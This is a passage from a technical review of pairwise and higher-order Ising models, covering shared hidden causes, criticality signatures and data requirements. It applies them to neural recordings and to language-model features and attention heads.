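For $w=1$ these are 0.41 and $-0.25$. The four-way term is negative because the pair terms grow with the square of $\sum_is_i$, while $\ln\cosh$ grows only linearly with $|\sum_is_i|$ once the sum is large. Three units have no three-way term here because reversing all of them leaves the probability unchanged. A field of $-1$ on $u$ breaks that symmetry, and three units then have a three-way coupling of 0.25.

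Several unobserved variables add their contributions if they have no links to one another, as the closed formula in *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning* (2020) shows. Whether higher-order terms appear depends on the kind of variable. *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2026) finds that hidden variables with a quadratic (Gaussian) weighting produce only pairwise couplings, while other kinds can produce interactions of every order. A Gaussian cause with unit variance produces couplings of exactly $w_iw_j$. Higher-order terms can therefore suggest a shared cause, but their absence does not rule one out.

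Recording more units reduces the problem. With $w=1$, the coupling between any two units is 0.66 in a group of two, 0.47 in a group of three and 0.41 in a group of four, because the additional units carry information about $u$.

### Inside a layer, every coupling comes from shared causes

Write $x$ for the activations that enter a layer of a feed-forward network. Each unit in the layer computes its state from $x$ by some function $f_i$, and no unit's state enters another's function. The distribution of joint states is

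$$P(s)=\sum_x P(x)\prod_i\big[s_i=f_i(x)\big],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. The couplings within the layer depend on the functions and on $P(x)$, the distribution of inputs, and on nothing else. Two heads in the same layer of a transformer are in this position, as are two features of one sparse autoencoder. If the units come from different layers, a coupling can mix shared input with a real influence of the earlier unit on the later one.

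The covariance between two neurons' weighted sums is $w_i^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,w_j$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are their weight vectors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $x$. $\Sigma$ depends on the text and on how the earlier layers transform it. Neurons with nearly the same weights will be correlated on almost any text, but neurons with perpendicular weights can be correlated on one corpus and uncorrelated on another.

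The coupling between two features can change with the corpus even when the network's weights stay the same. In an invented example, one feature responds to Latin phrases and another to citations of court cases. Each is on half the time in legal text and 2% of the time in other text, and within either kind of text they are independent. Their coupling is zero on a corpus of purely legal text, 0.36 if half the corpus is legal text, and 0.63 if a tenth is.

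Bhalla and colleagues argue that conditioning on the rest of the population isolates the dependencies among features that jointly represent a concept. In this example, the argument fully holds if the fit includes a third feature that is on exactly when the text is legal, because the coupling between the other two then disappears. But if the third feature is right only 90% of the time, in a corpus that is half legal, the coupling between the other two is 0.08 when the third is on and 0.63 when it is off. A pairwise model has only one coupling for both cases.

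A shared cause is sometimes of interest, since a concept such as temperature is itself an unobserved variable that links the features representing it. But a common topic can link features in the same way, which makes the two cases hard to distinguish.

### Dependence in a network without noise

In a noise-free network, we cannot separate couplings from the effects of shared inputs by holding the input fixed. The input determines every unit, so fixing it leaves no variation from which to estimate a coupling.

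Related measures of dependence also fail. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, is infinite between the input and a continuous, noiseless activation that varies with it, because the input determines the activation exactly. Hu and Príncipe (2026), in *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*, tried to estimate it during training and found that the estimate grew without bound. They therefore add assumed Gaussian noise to the features, which makes the value finite but dependent on the assumed variance. For a Gaussian feature, reducing the noise variance tenfold adds as much as 1.15 nats, and the effective variances they suggest for ordinary autoencoders range from $10^{-4}$ down to $10^{-9}$.

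Binarisation makes the information finite, because an on/off unit can carry at most 0.69 nats about its input, but the unit still does not vary when the input is fixed. A researcher can instead fix part of the input, such as the topic or the current token, and refit the couplings. The new couplings describe the dependence that remains between units given that part, and specifying the input in more detail would leave less dependence.

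### Separating the stimulus from the circuit

Biological neurons respond differently each time an animal or an isolated retina receives the same stimulus. Neuroscientists use this variation to divide correlations into two parts. If $r_i(t)$ is the average of $s_i$ at moment $t$ over many repetitions of a film, the total covariance is

$$C_{ij}=\operatorname{Cov}_t\big(r_i(t),r_j(t)\big)+\big\langle\operatorname{Cov}(s_i,s_j\mid t)\big\rangle_t.$$

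The first term is the stimulus (or signal) correlation, which arises because the film drives both cells. The second is the noise correlation, which remains when the stimulus is held fixed. An ordinary Ising fit uses only the sum of the two. In a noise-free network the second term is zero, so the couplings between units reflect only the stimulus correlation, which neuroscientists try to remove.

One way to remove it is to let the fields follow the stimulus while the couplings stay constant:

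$$P(s\mid t)=\frac{1}{Z(t)}\exp\Big(\sum_ih_i(t)s_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j\Big).$$

In *Stimulus-dependent maximum entropy models of neural population codes* (2012), Granot-Atedgi, Tkačik and colleagues fitted such a model to 100 cells in a salamander's retina, which saw the same ten seconds of flickering light 726 times. Each cell's field was a function of the recent light intensity, weighted by a filter for that cell. Of the 500 most frequent patterns in the recording, 434 were among the 500 that the model made most probable. Without couplings, the model implied an entropy of 770 bits per second at a fixed stimulus, which is impossible because the entropy of all the responses together was at most 730. The modelled effect of the stimulus clearly did not account for all the dependence among the cells.

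The couplings were mostly smaller than those of an ordinary Ising fit but had the same signs and nearly the same order. This is the best evidence that an ordinary fit can identify the right pairs even when it ignores the stimulus. However, the stimulus had no spatial structure. A film of natural scenes would be a harder test because nearby cells would receive similar input.

The model also missed the noise correlations by about 25%. Granot-Atedgi and colleagues suspect that one filter per cell cannot capture everything a cell responds to, so the fit attributes some stimulus correlation to noise. In *Separating intrinsic interactions from extrinsic correlations in a network of sensory neurons* (2018), Ferrari, Deny and colleagues treat this misattribution as a general flaw of fitting fields and couplings together. Where the fields fail to predict a cell, the other cells' activity substitutes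 for the stimulus through the couplings. In the earlier study, adding couplings had raised the correlation between single cells' predicted and measured average responses from 0.69 to 0.74. Granot-Atedgi and colleagues counted this as a success, but Ferrari and colleagues cite it as a sign that the couplings were carrying information about the stimulus.

They instead fit the couplings first, using a repeated film and a separate field for every cell in every time bin. The model then reproduces each cell's average response exactly, whatever its cause, so the couplings account only for noise correlations. They applied this to cells of one type in rat retinas, using two stimuli, a film of two moving bars and a flickering checkerboard. The couplings from the two stimuli agreed, whereas ordinary Ising couplings differ between stimuli. Couplings fitted to the checkerboard also predicted the noise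 correlations during the film of bars.

Even a stable coupling does not necessarily indicate a connection. Ferrari and colleagues list noise from shared photoreceptors as one source of noise correlation, and this noise is another unrecorded common input.

In other data the stimulus explained nearly everything. Tyrcha, Roudi and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Nonstationarity on Models Inferred from Neural Data*, studied 40 salamander cells during 120 repetitions of a film of natural scenes. They used a kinetic Ising model, in which each unit's next state depends on the current states. A model with time-varying fields and no couplings fitted the data better than one with constant fields and couplings, once there were enough repetitions to estimate the extra parameters. This took 28 repetitions under one standard penalty for parameters and 55 under a stricter one. When they added couplings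 to the time-varying model and fitted each half of the data separately, the couplings between different cells in one half had no visible relation to those in the other.

The two models measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the stable couplings in the rat. Tyrcha and colleagues' couplings link activity in one 20-millisecond bin to activity in the next, whereas the noise correlations in the rat were clear only within a single bin of about 17 milliseconds. With bins of 2 or 5 milliseconds, Tyrcha and colleagues found some positive couplings that replicated. They suggest that these could come from electrical junctions between cells or input from unrecorded cells, or be a side effect of smoothing the fields.

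In another test, on a simulated piece of cortex with known connections, the method clearly identified the strong inhibitory connections but did not distinguish the weak excitatory ones from the many unconnected pairs.

The method of Ferrari and colleagues cannot be used on a language model, because the activations do not vary when a text is repeated. An Ising model could instead use fields that depend on the topic or the token, but then the warning from Ferrari and colleagues would apply in full, because the couplings would absorb every aspect of the text that the fields left out.

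### Adding the unobserved units to the model

If the shared cause is unknown, another option is to include hidden units in the model and infer their connections from the activity of the recorded units. Dunn and Roudi (2013), in *Learning and inference in a nonequilibrium Ising model with hidden nodes*, did this for simulated kinetic networks of 100 units, ten of them hidden, using a million time steps. The couplings inferred by a simple mean-field method diverged, but a version with corrections similar to TAP recovered all the couplings well, even those between hidden units.

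When they hid more of the network, that method became unstable too. Setting the couplings between hidden units to zero made it stable, and it then recovered the other couplings well with half of the network hidden. The couplings among recorded units were more accurate than in a fit that ignored the hidden units. They could also estimate the number of hidden units from the data, because the quality of the fit per unit peaked at the correct number, ten.

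Recorded data cannot fully determine the connections of hidden units. Tyrcha and Hertz (2013), in *Network Inference with Hidden Units*, point out that the recorded data stay the same if we reverse the sign of all connections to and from a hidden unit, or swap the labels of two hidden units. With $n$ hidden units there are therefore $2^n\times n!$ equivalent solutions, or about 3.7 billion for ten. This is harmless to someone who only wants the couplings among recorded units, since those are the same in every equivalent solution.

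These successes relied on simulated networks that had exactly the form the method assumed, and on the order of events in time, which helped to separate influences from shared causes. A single snapshot of a layer has no time order, and a text, as a shared cause, can vary in far more ways than ten on/off units.

### Couplings and latent variables as two descriptions

Statisticians call an unobserved variable that explains the dependence among observed ones a latent variable. The review *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) contrasts two ways to explain the same table of correlations: a network of couplings, or a few common inputs to units that have no links. The two overlap more than this suggests. Meshulam and Bialek show that any pairwise Ising model is exactly equivalent to a model of independent units, each responding to its own fluctuating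 field. The step is the one above in reverse. For Gaussian fields $\phi_i$ with covariance matrix $J$,

$$\exp\Big(\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}s_is_j\Big)=\Big\langle\exp\Big(\sum_i\phi_is_i\Big)\Big\rangle_\phi.$$

A covariance matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, but adding large enough constants to the diagonal of the coupling matrix removes them without changing the model, because $s_i^2$ is always 1. Physicists can describe magnets in the same two ways, with the atoms acting on each other or with each atom responding only to its local magnetic field.

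This rewriting is no simpler, since it replaces the couplings among $N$ units with $N$ correlated fields. The latent description is simpler when a few variables are enough. For 256 attention heads, an Ising model has 32,896 parameters, while a model with five latent variables has 1,536 (one field per head and one weight from each variable to each head). If the five variables predict held-out text as well as the couplings do, there is little reason to prefer the couplings. The couplings are the more compact description when the dependence consists of many separate pairs with little in common, which a few latent variables will miss.

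Both descriptions can be useful without being causal. A fitted Ising model can predict how often a pattern occurs and suggest which units belong together, whatever made the units dependent. For units in one layer, however, only the latent-variable account correctly predicts that forcing one unit on leaves the others unchanged.

### Signs of criticality without tuning

The choice of description matters most when researchers interpret the fitted network as a physical system. Ising models of neurons often appear to be near a critical point, although few of the possible sets of couplings would put them there. Short recordings can make a model appear critical, but this also happens with plenty of data. One common sign of criticality is Zipf's law, in which the frequency of an activity pattern is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common pattern is a tenth as frequent as the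 first.

Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, show that an unobserved variable is enough to produce it. Take $N$ units with no couplings, all subject to the same field $h$, which varies from sample to sample with distribution $q(h)$:

$$P(s)=\int q(h)\prod_{i=1}^N\frac{e^{hs_i}}{2\cosh h}\,dh.$$

Let $m$ be the average of the $s_i$ in a given state. For large $N$, nearly all of the integral comes from fields close to the one for which $\tanh h=m$, and the result is

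$$-\ln P(s)\approx N\,H(m),\qquad H(m)=-\tfrac{1+m}{2}\ln\tfrac{1+m}{2}-\tfrac{1-m}{2}\ln\tfrac{1-m}{2}.$$

A widely varying field makes many values of the average $m$ fairly common, and the probability of each value is divided equally among the states with that average. There are approximately $e^{NH(m)}$ such states, so the probability of each state is about one divided by the number of states like it, which is Zipf's law.

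Zipf's law appears only if the field $h$ varies enough and there are many units. With 100 units, the law failed when the standard deviation of $h$ was 0.1 but held for standard deviations from 1 to 100. The units need not be identical or uncoupled. In simulations of 200 units with random couplings, the slope of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes was $-1.011$, close to the $-1$ that Zipf's law predicts. Tyrcha and colleagues found that a model of uncoupled cells with time-varying fields also reproduced the Zipf-like pattern in their retinal data, which others had taken as evidence of a critical network.

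Other signs of criticality have similar explanations. *Signatures of criticality arise in simple neural population models with correlations* (2016) finds that the specific heat, which measures how much the log-probability of states varies, diverges as the population grows whenever the average correlation is positive and independent of population size. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (2023) reports cascades of activity whose sizes follow a power law in a population driven by a few latent variables. More detailed patterns can require more latent variables. The simulations in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems* (2020) needed at least five to reproduce the scaling seen in neural recordings.

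Carcamo and Lynn (2026), in *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons*, found that the inverse problem itself is one reason fitted models lie near critical points. They fitted a model with one field and one coupling shared by all neurons to each of 146 recordings from mice. The recordings differed greatly in activity and correlation, yet nearly all the fitted models lay close to critical points. In large populations, a small region of parameters near those points covers a large range of possible measurements, so very different recordings lead to nearly the same model.

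Meshulam and Bialek take the evidence for criticality more seriously. They point out that in models of 120 retinal cells, the specific heat peaks within about 10% of the fitted interaction strength, and that this is not true of models with somewhat weaker or stronger interactions. They also say that the correlations in the retina are not simply inherited from its visual input.

The frequencies of states may not be enough to tell whether couplings reflect interactions or a shared external input. *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (Ngampruetikorn, Nemenman and Schwab, 2023) shows that when every unit has the same coupling with every other, the Ising model is equivalent to independent units in one shared, fluctuating field. At the critical point, the variance of this field falls as $1/\sqrt N$ with the number of units $N$, whereas the variance of a field with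 an external cause stays constant. There is a continuum of cases between these, and if the variance falls slowly enough, no realistic recording can distinguish interactions from an external cause. Changing the input can help distinguish them, because narrowing the range of stimuli, or of texts, should weaken the signs of criticality if the variation comes from outside.

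## Are pairwise couplings enough, and can higher-order ones be estimated?

A pairwise Ising model cannot represent a dependence among three units that is not visible in any pair, and its pair couplings may be misleading when such a dependence exists. People who model neurons have argued since 2006 about how much this matters. The answer depends largely on how many units they fit and how often those units are on.

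### A coupling among three units

The simplest higher-order coupling links three units and nothing else:

$$P(s)\propto\exp(K\,s_1s_2s_3).$$

Summing over the two values of $s_3$ gives units 1 and 2 a joint distribution proportional to $e^{Ks_1s_2}+e^{-Ks_1s_2}=2\cosh K$, which is the same for all four states of the pair. Units 1 and 2 are therefore independent, and by symmetry so are the other two pairs. All pair correlations are zero, and a pairwise fit to unlimited data sets every coupling to zero. The three units together are still dependent. With $K=0.5$, $s_3$ equals the product $s_1s_2$ in 73% of samples, so any two of the units help predict the third.

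The size of such terms, and even the presence of lower-order ones, depends on how the units are coded. Write $s_i=2x_i-1$, so that $x_i$ is 1 for on and 0 for off. Then

$$K s_1s_2s_3=8Kx_1x_2x_3-4K(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)+2K(x_1+x_2+x_3)-K.$$

For $K=0.5$, the triple coefficient in 0/1 coding is 4 and each pair has a coefficient of $-2$, although the same distribution has no pairwise term in $\pm1$ coding. In 0/1 coding, a pair coefficient describes how two units are related when all the others are off. Here it is negative because units 1 and 2 tend to disagree when unit 3 is off. They tend to agree just as strongly when unit 3 is on, and the pair coefficient in $\pm1$ coding is zero because it averages over both cases.

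A paper that reports pairwise interactions alongside triple ones has to state whether it codes units as 0/1 or ±1, or the pairwise numbers mean little. The highest-order coefficients are less sensitive to this choice, because recoding only multiplies them by a constant. A plain Ising fit avoids the problem, because a distribution with no terms beyond pairs in one coding has none in the other.

### What a pairwise fit does with a triple term

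Let unit 3 have a field, so that it is on in a fraction $q$ of samples, and keep $K$ as the only coupling:

$$P(s)\propto\exp(h_3s_3+K\,s_1s_2s_3).$$

The average of $s_1s_2$ is now $m_3\tanh K$, where $m_3=2q-1$ is the average of $s_3$. The correlations of unit 3 with the other two are still zero. The pairwise fit therefore gives

$$J_{12}=\operatorname{artanh}(m_3\tanh K)$$

and no other couplings. With $K=0.5$ this is $-0.49$ if unit 3 is on in 1% of samples, $-0.39$ at 10%, zero at 50% and $+0.39$ at 90%. A researcher could thus find that two features repel each other in one corpus and attract in another, only because a third feature is more common in the second.

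For weak couplings the general rule is approximately

$$J_{ij}^{\text{fit}}\approx J_{ij}+\sum_k K_{ijk}m_k.$$

Each omitted triple term shifts the fitted pair coupling in proportion to the third unit's average state, $m_k$. *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning* likewise argues that most existing methods get even the pair couplings wrong because they stop at pairs. The shift is harmless for units that are nearly always off, provided the researcher reads the fitted coupling as the relation between two features when the others are off. For attention heads split at their medians, every $m_k$ is zero, so the shift disappears to this order and the triple terms go unnoticed.

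### The retina result

Whether real systems have strong triple terms is an empirical question. To answer it, Schneidman and colleagues compared three entropies. $S_1$ belongs to a model of independent units with the right single-unit averages, $S_2$ to the pairwise model, and $S$ to the data. The difference $S_1-S$ measures all the dependence among the units, of whatever order, and the share that pairs capture is

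$$\frac{S_1-S_2}{S_1-S}.$$

They recorded 40 cells from a salamander's retina during natural films. Across 250 groups of ten cells, this share was about 90%.

This was surprising because the pair correlations were so weak. Ninety percent of them lay between $-0.02$ and $0.1$. Treating cells as independent was accurate to within a few percent for most pairs, but very inaccurate for the whole population. Ten of the 40 cells fired within the same 20 milliseconds several times a minute, whereas independent cells would do so once every three weeks. In the groups of ten, many weak pair couplings added up to nearly all of the departure from independence, so special mechanisms that act on many cells at once were not needed to explain most of it. The share explained by pair couplings stayed near 90% with other films, other time windows, a guinea pig's retina and cultured cells from the cortex.

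### Small, quiet groups always look pairwise

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, objected that groups of this size would have passed the test anyway. Let $\Delta_N$ be the share of the dependence that pairs miss in a group of $N$ units, and let $p$ be the average probability that a unit is on. When $Np$ is well below one,

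$$\Delta_N\approx c\,(N-2)\,p,$$

where $c$ depends only on correlations among two and three units, not on $N$ or $p$. The reason is that states with three units on are very rare in such a group. Errors about pairs cost an independent model an amount proportional to $N(N-1)p^2$, while errors about triples cost a pairwise model an amount proportional to $N(N-1)(N-2)p^3$. The second is much smaller than the first for almost any true distribution.

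The pairwise model therefore looks excellent in a small group and gets steadily worse as units are added, until $N$ approaches $1/p$. Beyond that point, its performance depends on correlations of every order, which the small group does not show. Schneidman and colleagues worked at $Np\approx0.35$, and two studies of cortical cells worked between 0.06 and 0.4. In simulations with three-way couplings and $p=0.024$, the formula held almost perfectly up to ten units, the largest group tested, but those data would not have shown how the model performs in larger groups.

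Recording in shorter time windows lowers $p$ and makes the fit look even better, but neighbouring windows are then no longer independent. Raising the threshold at which a feature counts as on would also lower $p$, and so make a language-model fit look better than it is.

In the autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues fitted, the average feature is on in one token in 512. Ten such features have $Np\approx0.02$, so a good pairwise fit to them is no evidence that pairs are enough. A real test would need well over 512 such features, unless the researcher picks unusually common features or a corpus in which the features are unusually common. Heads split at their medians have $p=0.5$, so the guarantee never applies to them, and a pairwise fit to even five heads is informative.

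There is a second reason for doubt about small, quiet groups. In this regime the pair coupling in 0/1 coding is close to

$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ and }j\text{ on})}{P(i\text{ on})\,P(j\text{ on})}.$$

This quantity only compares how often two units are active together with how often they would be by chance, so computing it doesn't require an Ising model. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham suggest plotting the fitted couplings against it. If the two match, the fit has added almost nothing.

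Their argument does not rule out small studies in which each unit is coupled only to a few neighbours, because the relevant quantity is then $p$ times the number of neighbours, which stays the same as the population grows. Roudi, Aurell and Hertz describe recordings from primate retina in which couplings between adjacent cells alone missed only 1 to 2% of the dependence, in groups of up to 100 cells. Those retinas received either no patterned stimulus or random flicker, so the cells had no long-range correlations. It was still unclear how well such couplings would do with natural scenes, which create long-range correlations and are surely more like text than random flicker is.

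### Strongly coupled networks can look pairwise too

The opposite extreme is a network whose units constrain one another so tightly that few states remain possible. Merchan and Nemenman (2015), in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models*, begin with logic gates. Suppose unit 3 is the exclusive-or (XOR) of units 1 and 2, meaning it is on when exactly one of them is. This is a pure three-way dependence, the limit of a very strong negative $K$ in the formula above. Now let unit 4 be the XOR of units 2 and 3. Checking the four combinations of units 1 and 2 shows that unit 4 always equals unit 1. The two three-way gates together therefore produce a perfect pairwise relation between units that no gate connects directly. As more gates are added to the chain, a pairwise model can account for all but one of them.

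They then built thousands of random networks of 10 to 22 units, with noisy couplings that were either all three-way or all four-way. These networks were small enough to sum over every state, so there was no sampling error. The pairwise model's error peaked at about 0.3 bits per unit, when the entropy of the network was a little over half its maximum. When the entropy was a quarter of the maximum, the error fell to 0.07 bits per unit for three-way couplings and 0.04 for four-way ones. The networks at this lower entropy still had dozens of probable states that differed widely from one another, so they were not frozen. At a given entropy, the pairwise model fit the more densely and strongly coupled networks better.

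Merchan and Nemenman suggest this may be good news for people who fit pairwise models to biological data. But the fitted couplings are a poor guide to which units interact, because the model gets the frequencies of states nearly right with couplings that have little to do with the ones that generated the data.

### What goes wrong in larger populations

*Pairwise maximum-entropy models and their Glauber dynamics* (Rostami, Porta Mana and Helias, 2016) fitted a pairwise model to the activity of 159 neurons in a macaque's motor cortex. The model predicted that the population would switch between a quiet regime, which resembled the data, and one with many more active cells. For some population sizes, 90% of the neurons in the second regime fired within a few milliseconds of one another, which nobody observes in a working cortex.

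A simple case shows where the second regime comes from. Let every unit be on with probability $\mu$ and every pair have the same correlation $\rho>0$. Macke, Opper and Bethge (2010), in *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity*, show that in a very large population the pairwise maximum entropy model allows only two values for the fraction of units that are on:

$$r_\pm=\tfrac12\pm\sqrt{\tfrac14-\mu(1-\mu)(1-\rho)}.$$

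For $\mu=\rho=0.1$, the two activity levels are 8.9% and 91.1%. To get the right average, the model must spend 1.3% of its time with 91.1% of the units on. Positive correlations mean that the fraction of active units has to vary. There are as many states with 91% of the units on as with 91% off, so rare jumps between these mirror images produce the required variation with the least loss of entropy. The model therefore includes a high-activity regime that nobody measured, even though the maximum entropy principle is meant to add no structure beyond the measurements.

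Rostami and colleagues estimate that two regimes are bound to appear with 500 or more neurons if the average correlation exceeds 0.05. They explain that a researcher can miss the problem because a simulation that starts in the quiet regime may never cross to the other one. Boltzmann learning then adjusts the couplings until the quiet regime alone reproduces the data. The result passes a check by the same kind of simulation, but it is not the maximum entropy model. To fix this, they add a term that acts as shared inhibition when too many units become active.

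Pseudolikelihood fits the couplings without simulating the model, so the fit doesn't show whether the model produces realistic activity. It is worth simulating the fitted model from two starting points, one with few units on and one with most of them on, and comparing the number of active units with the recording. If a model of sparse features settles into a state with thousands of them on, it doesn't describe the whole population correctly, however plausible its individual couplings look.

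Many researchers still find pairwise models impressive. Meshulam and Bialek consider the models' predictions extraordinarily successful in at least some cases. *Searching for collective behavior in a small brain* (Chen, Randi and colleagues, 2018) reports that a pairwise model with three states per cell predicted higher-order statistics in groups of up to 50 neurons from a worm.

In the largest recent test, *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) used logistic regression to predict the activity of each of 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus from a weighted sum of others. The regression for the typical neuron needed 214 others and explained over 90% of its entropy. Of the triplet correlations Lynn checked, the regressions predicted 99.85% to within two standard errors. However, triplets of rarely active cells have large standard errors, so many of these checks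 were probably easy to pass. Lynn also did not combine the separate regressions into one distribution over all the cells, so this study does not test for the second regime.

Small errors in each triple can also add up, because the number of triples grows as $N^3$. Macke, Opper and Bethge calculated the effect for their model population with dependencies of every order. With $\mu=\rho=0.1$, pairs capture 98.7% of the dependence in a group of five units but only 57% in a very large population.

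### Thresholds create higher-order terms

That population is especially relevant here because its higher-order terms come from thresholds. Each unit has a continuous input, the inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and a unit is on when its input is positive. Means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so the inputs themselves have no interactions beyond pairs. Thresholding introduces higher-order terms because the probability of an on/off state is the integral of the Gaussian over one orthant of the input space, and the logarithm of that integral is generally not a sum of single-unit and pair terms.

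Take three units whose inputs correlate at 0.5, each on in 10% of samples. Numerical integration gives these probabilities:

| State | Probability of each such state |
|---|---|
| All off | 0.7816 |
| One particular unit on | 0.0508 |
| Two particular units on | 0.0168 |
| All on | 0.0156 |

With the third unit off, the log-odds ratio between the other two is $\ln[0.0168\times0.7816/0.0508^2]=1.63$. With the third unit on, it is 1.03. The difference of $-0.60$ is the triple coefficient in 0/1 coding. In $\pm1$ coding it becomes $K=-0.075$, and the average pair coupling is 0.33. The link plausibly weakens because the inputs are probably high in general when the third unit is on, so the state of one more unit adds less information. Macke, Opper and Bethge likewise find that triple terms in their model usually make joint activity rarer when all three correlations have the same sign, which matches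 some recordings from cortex. Some researchers had expected shared input to do the opposite.

Thresholding jointly Gaussian inputs at their medians creates weaker higher-order couplings than thresholding them far out in the tail. Flipping all the units then leaves the distribution unchanged, so there are no odd-order terms. Four units whose inputs correlate at 0.5 have pair couplings of 0.224 and a four-way coupling of only 0.021. This suggests that splitting attention heads at their medians does not by itself create large higher-order couplings, if the heads' continuous scores are close to jointly Gaussian after some rescaling of each one. Thresholding is more likely to create them among sparse features, whose thresholds lie far out in the tail.

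Whether pairwise couplings are enough depends partly on how strong the correlations are. For five units that are each on 10% of the time, raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.1 makes the dependence that a pairwise model doesn't capture ten times as large. This could explain why pairwise models did well in retina, where correlations are weak, and worse among neighbouring cells in cortex.

Real neurons seem to behave similarly. *A simple mechanism for higher-order correlations in integrate-and-fire neurons* (2013) finds strong higher-order correlations in simulated spiking cells with common input, much like those of thresholded Gaussians. *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* (2018), a review, says researchers debate how much the difference between thresholded Gaussians and the Ising model matters, since their entropies are often close.

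For a language model, a triple term between binarised features may therefore not be evidence of three-way processing in the network, because it can come from the researcher's decision to discard the features' strengths. Comparing the triple terms with those of a thresholded Gaussian that has the same averages and pair correlations would show how much thresholding leaves unexplained.

### Estimating couplings from state frequencies

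*Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning* proposes to read couplings of any order directly from the frequencies of states, without fitting a model. The pair interaction $I_{12}$ is the log-ratio that gave $J_{13}$ in the chain of three units, but taken with all other units off and, because the coding is 0/1, without the factor of $\tfrac14$. The triple interaction is the amount by which $I_{12}$ changes when unit 3 switches from off to on:

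$$I_{123}=\ln\frac{p_{111}\,p_{100}\,p_{010}\,p_{001}}{p_{110}\,p_{101}\,p_{011}\,p_{000}}.$$

Here $p_{110}$ is the probability that units 1 and 2 are on and unit 3 is off, and so on. States with an odd number of units on go in the numerator. For the example with $K=0.5$, the formulas correctly give $-2$ and 4. The order of the units does not matter, so $I_{123}$ is also the change in $I_{13}$ when unit 2 switches on.

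The method does not assume that higher-order interactions vanish, and it estimates only the interactions the researcher chooses. The paper calls it unbiased, meaning that its estimates converge to the true values with unlimited data. With little data, the logarithm of a small count is biased, and the estimate is infinite or undefined if one of the eight states never occurs.

Jansma (2023), in *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information*, points out that "all other units off" is only one possible background. Choosing "all other units on" gives a second set of values, called dual interactions. In the example, the pair interaction of $-2$ has a dual of $+2$. Together, the interactions and their duals distinguish all six kinds of two-input logic gate, which mutual information cannot do.

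Neither background is practical for a whole dictionary of features. If 64 of 32,768 features are on at a time on average and they are independent, the chance that all features outside a given group of three are off is about $e^{-64}$, or one in $10^{28}$. In a TopK autoencoder with $k$ above three, this normally never happens. The method is still usable because only the units that directly depend on the ones being studied need to be held fixed. The researcher first has to find these neighbours with tests of conditional independence. One such algorithm took less than 12 hours on an eight-core computer to find the neighbours of 5,361 genes. Leaving out a real neighbour biases the estimate, and Jansma derives the size of the bias from how strongly the omitted unit depends on the others.

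### How much text a triple term needs

Three independent features that are each on in one token in 512 are all on together once in $512^3$ tokens, or about 7.5 times per billion. A pair of them is on together 3.8 times per million tokens. The number of triple coincidences dominates the error of $I_{123}$. After a billion independent tokens, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{7.5}=0.37$, even if no neighbours have to be held fixed. A triple term that doubles the number of coincidences has a size of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is less than two standard errors. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 100 coincidences, or 13 billion tokens.

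Searching for interacting triples is harder than testing a given one. The dictionary of 32,768 features has 5.9 trillion triples. If all the features were independent and of average frequency, about one triple would coincide 35 or more times in a billion tokens by chance. A triple with a real interaction would therefore have to coincide about five times as often as chance predicts to stand out. Pair statistics help little in choosing candidates, because a triple term that makes three such features coincide ten times as often as they otherwise would raises the coincidences of each pair by less than 2%.

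When three attention heads are each split at their median, all eight joint states are common, so the 2,000 examples Xu used give a standard error for $K$ of about 0.022 if the heads are close to independent. But 256 heads form 2.8 million triples, and the largest value of $K$ arising by chance among them would be around 0.11. Holding neighbours fixed also greatly reduces the usable data. With ten independent neighbours, only about two of the 2,000 examples would have all ten in the required state, too few to cover the eight joint states.

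Logistic regression makes better use of the data because it does not require holding anything fixed. Adding the products $s_js_k$ as predictors extends pseudolikelihood to triple terms, since the coefficient of $s_js_k$ in the regression for unit $i$ is $2K_{ijk}$. For 256 heads, each regression then has 32,640 predictors, and without a penalty it would need more than 65,000 examples just to avoid separation. A more modest plan is to pick a small group of heads first and test the triples inside it on different text. A group of five has only ten triples. However, if the group was chosen by its pair couplings, the test will miss any triple interaction that does not show up in those couplings.

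### Reading couplings from a restricted Boltzmann machine

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) can estimate couplings of all orders together. It has a layer of visible units, which represent the data, and a layer of hidden units, whose role is learned in training. Couplings run only between the layers. Training adjusts the weights until the visible units' distribution matches the data. Summing out the hidden units, as in the previous section, then leaves direct couplings among the visible units.

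For visible units coded 0/1, the distribution after summing is

$$P(x)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i b_ix_i+\sum_\mu F_\mu\Big(\sum_i w_{i\mu}x_i\Big)\Big),$$

where $w_{i\mu}$ is the weight between visible unit $i$ and hidden unit $\mu$. The function $F_\mu$ depends on what kind of unit the hidden one is, and $F_\mu(0)=0$. Applying the log-ratio formula to this distribution gives

$$I_{12}=\sum_\mu\big[F_\mu(w_{1\mu}+w_{2\mu})-F_\mu(w_{1\mu})-F_\mu(w_{2\mu})\big],$$

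and the triple interaction follows in the same way from sums of one, two and three weights. *Machine learning determination of dynamical parameters* (2018) derived such a formula for every order and applied it to an RBM trained on the two-dimensional Ising model. Decelle and co-authors later pursued the approach in *Inferring effective couplings with restricted Boltzmann machines* (2024).

The attraction is that every sample helps to determine every weight, so the RBM can assign a triple interaction to units that have never been on together. That value is an extrapolation, and it depends on the kind of hidden unit. *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* compares four kinds, which differ in how a hidden unit's typical value depends on its input. For a single hidden unit with no bias and a weight of 1 to each of three visible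 units, the formulas give:

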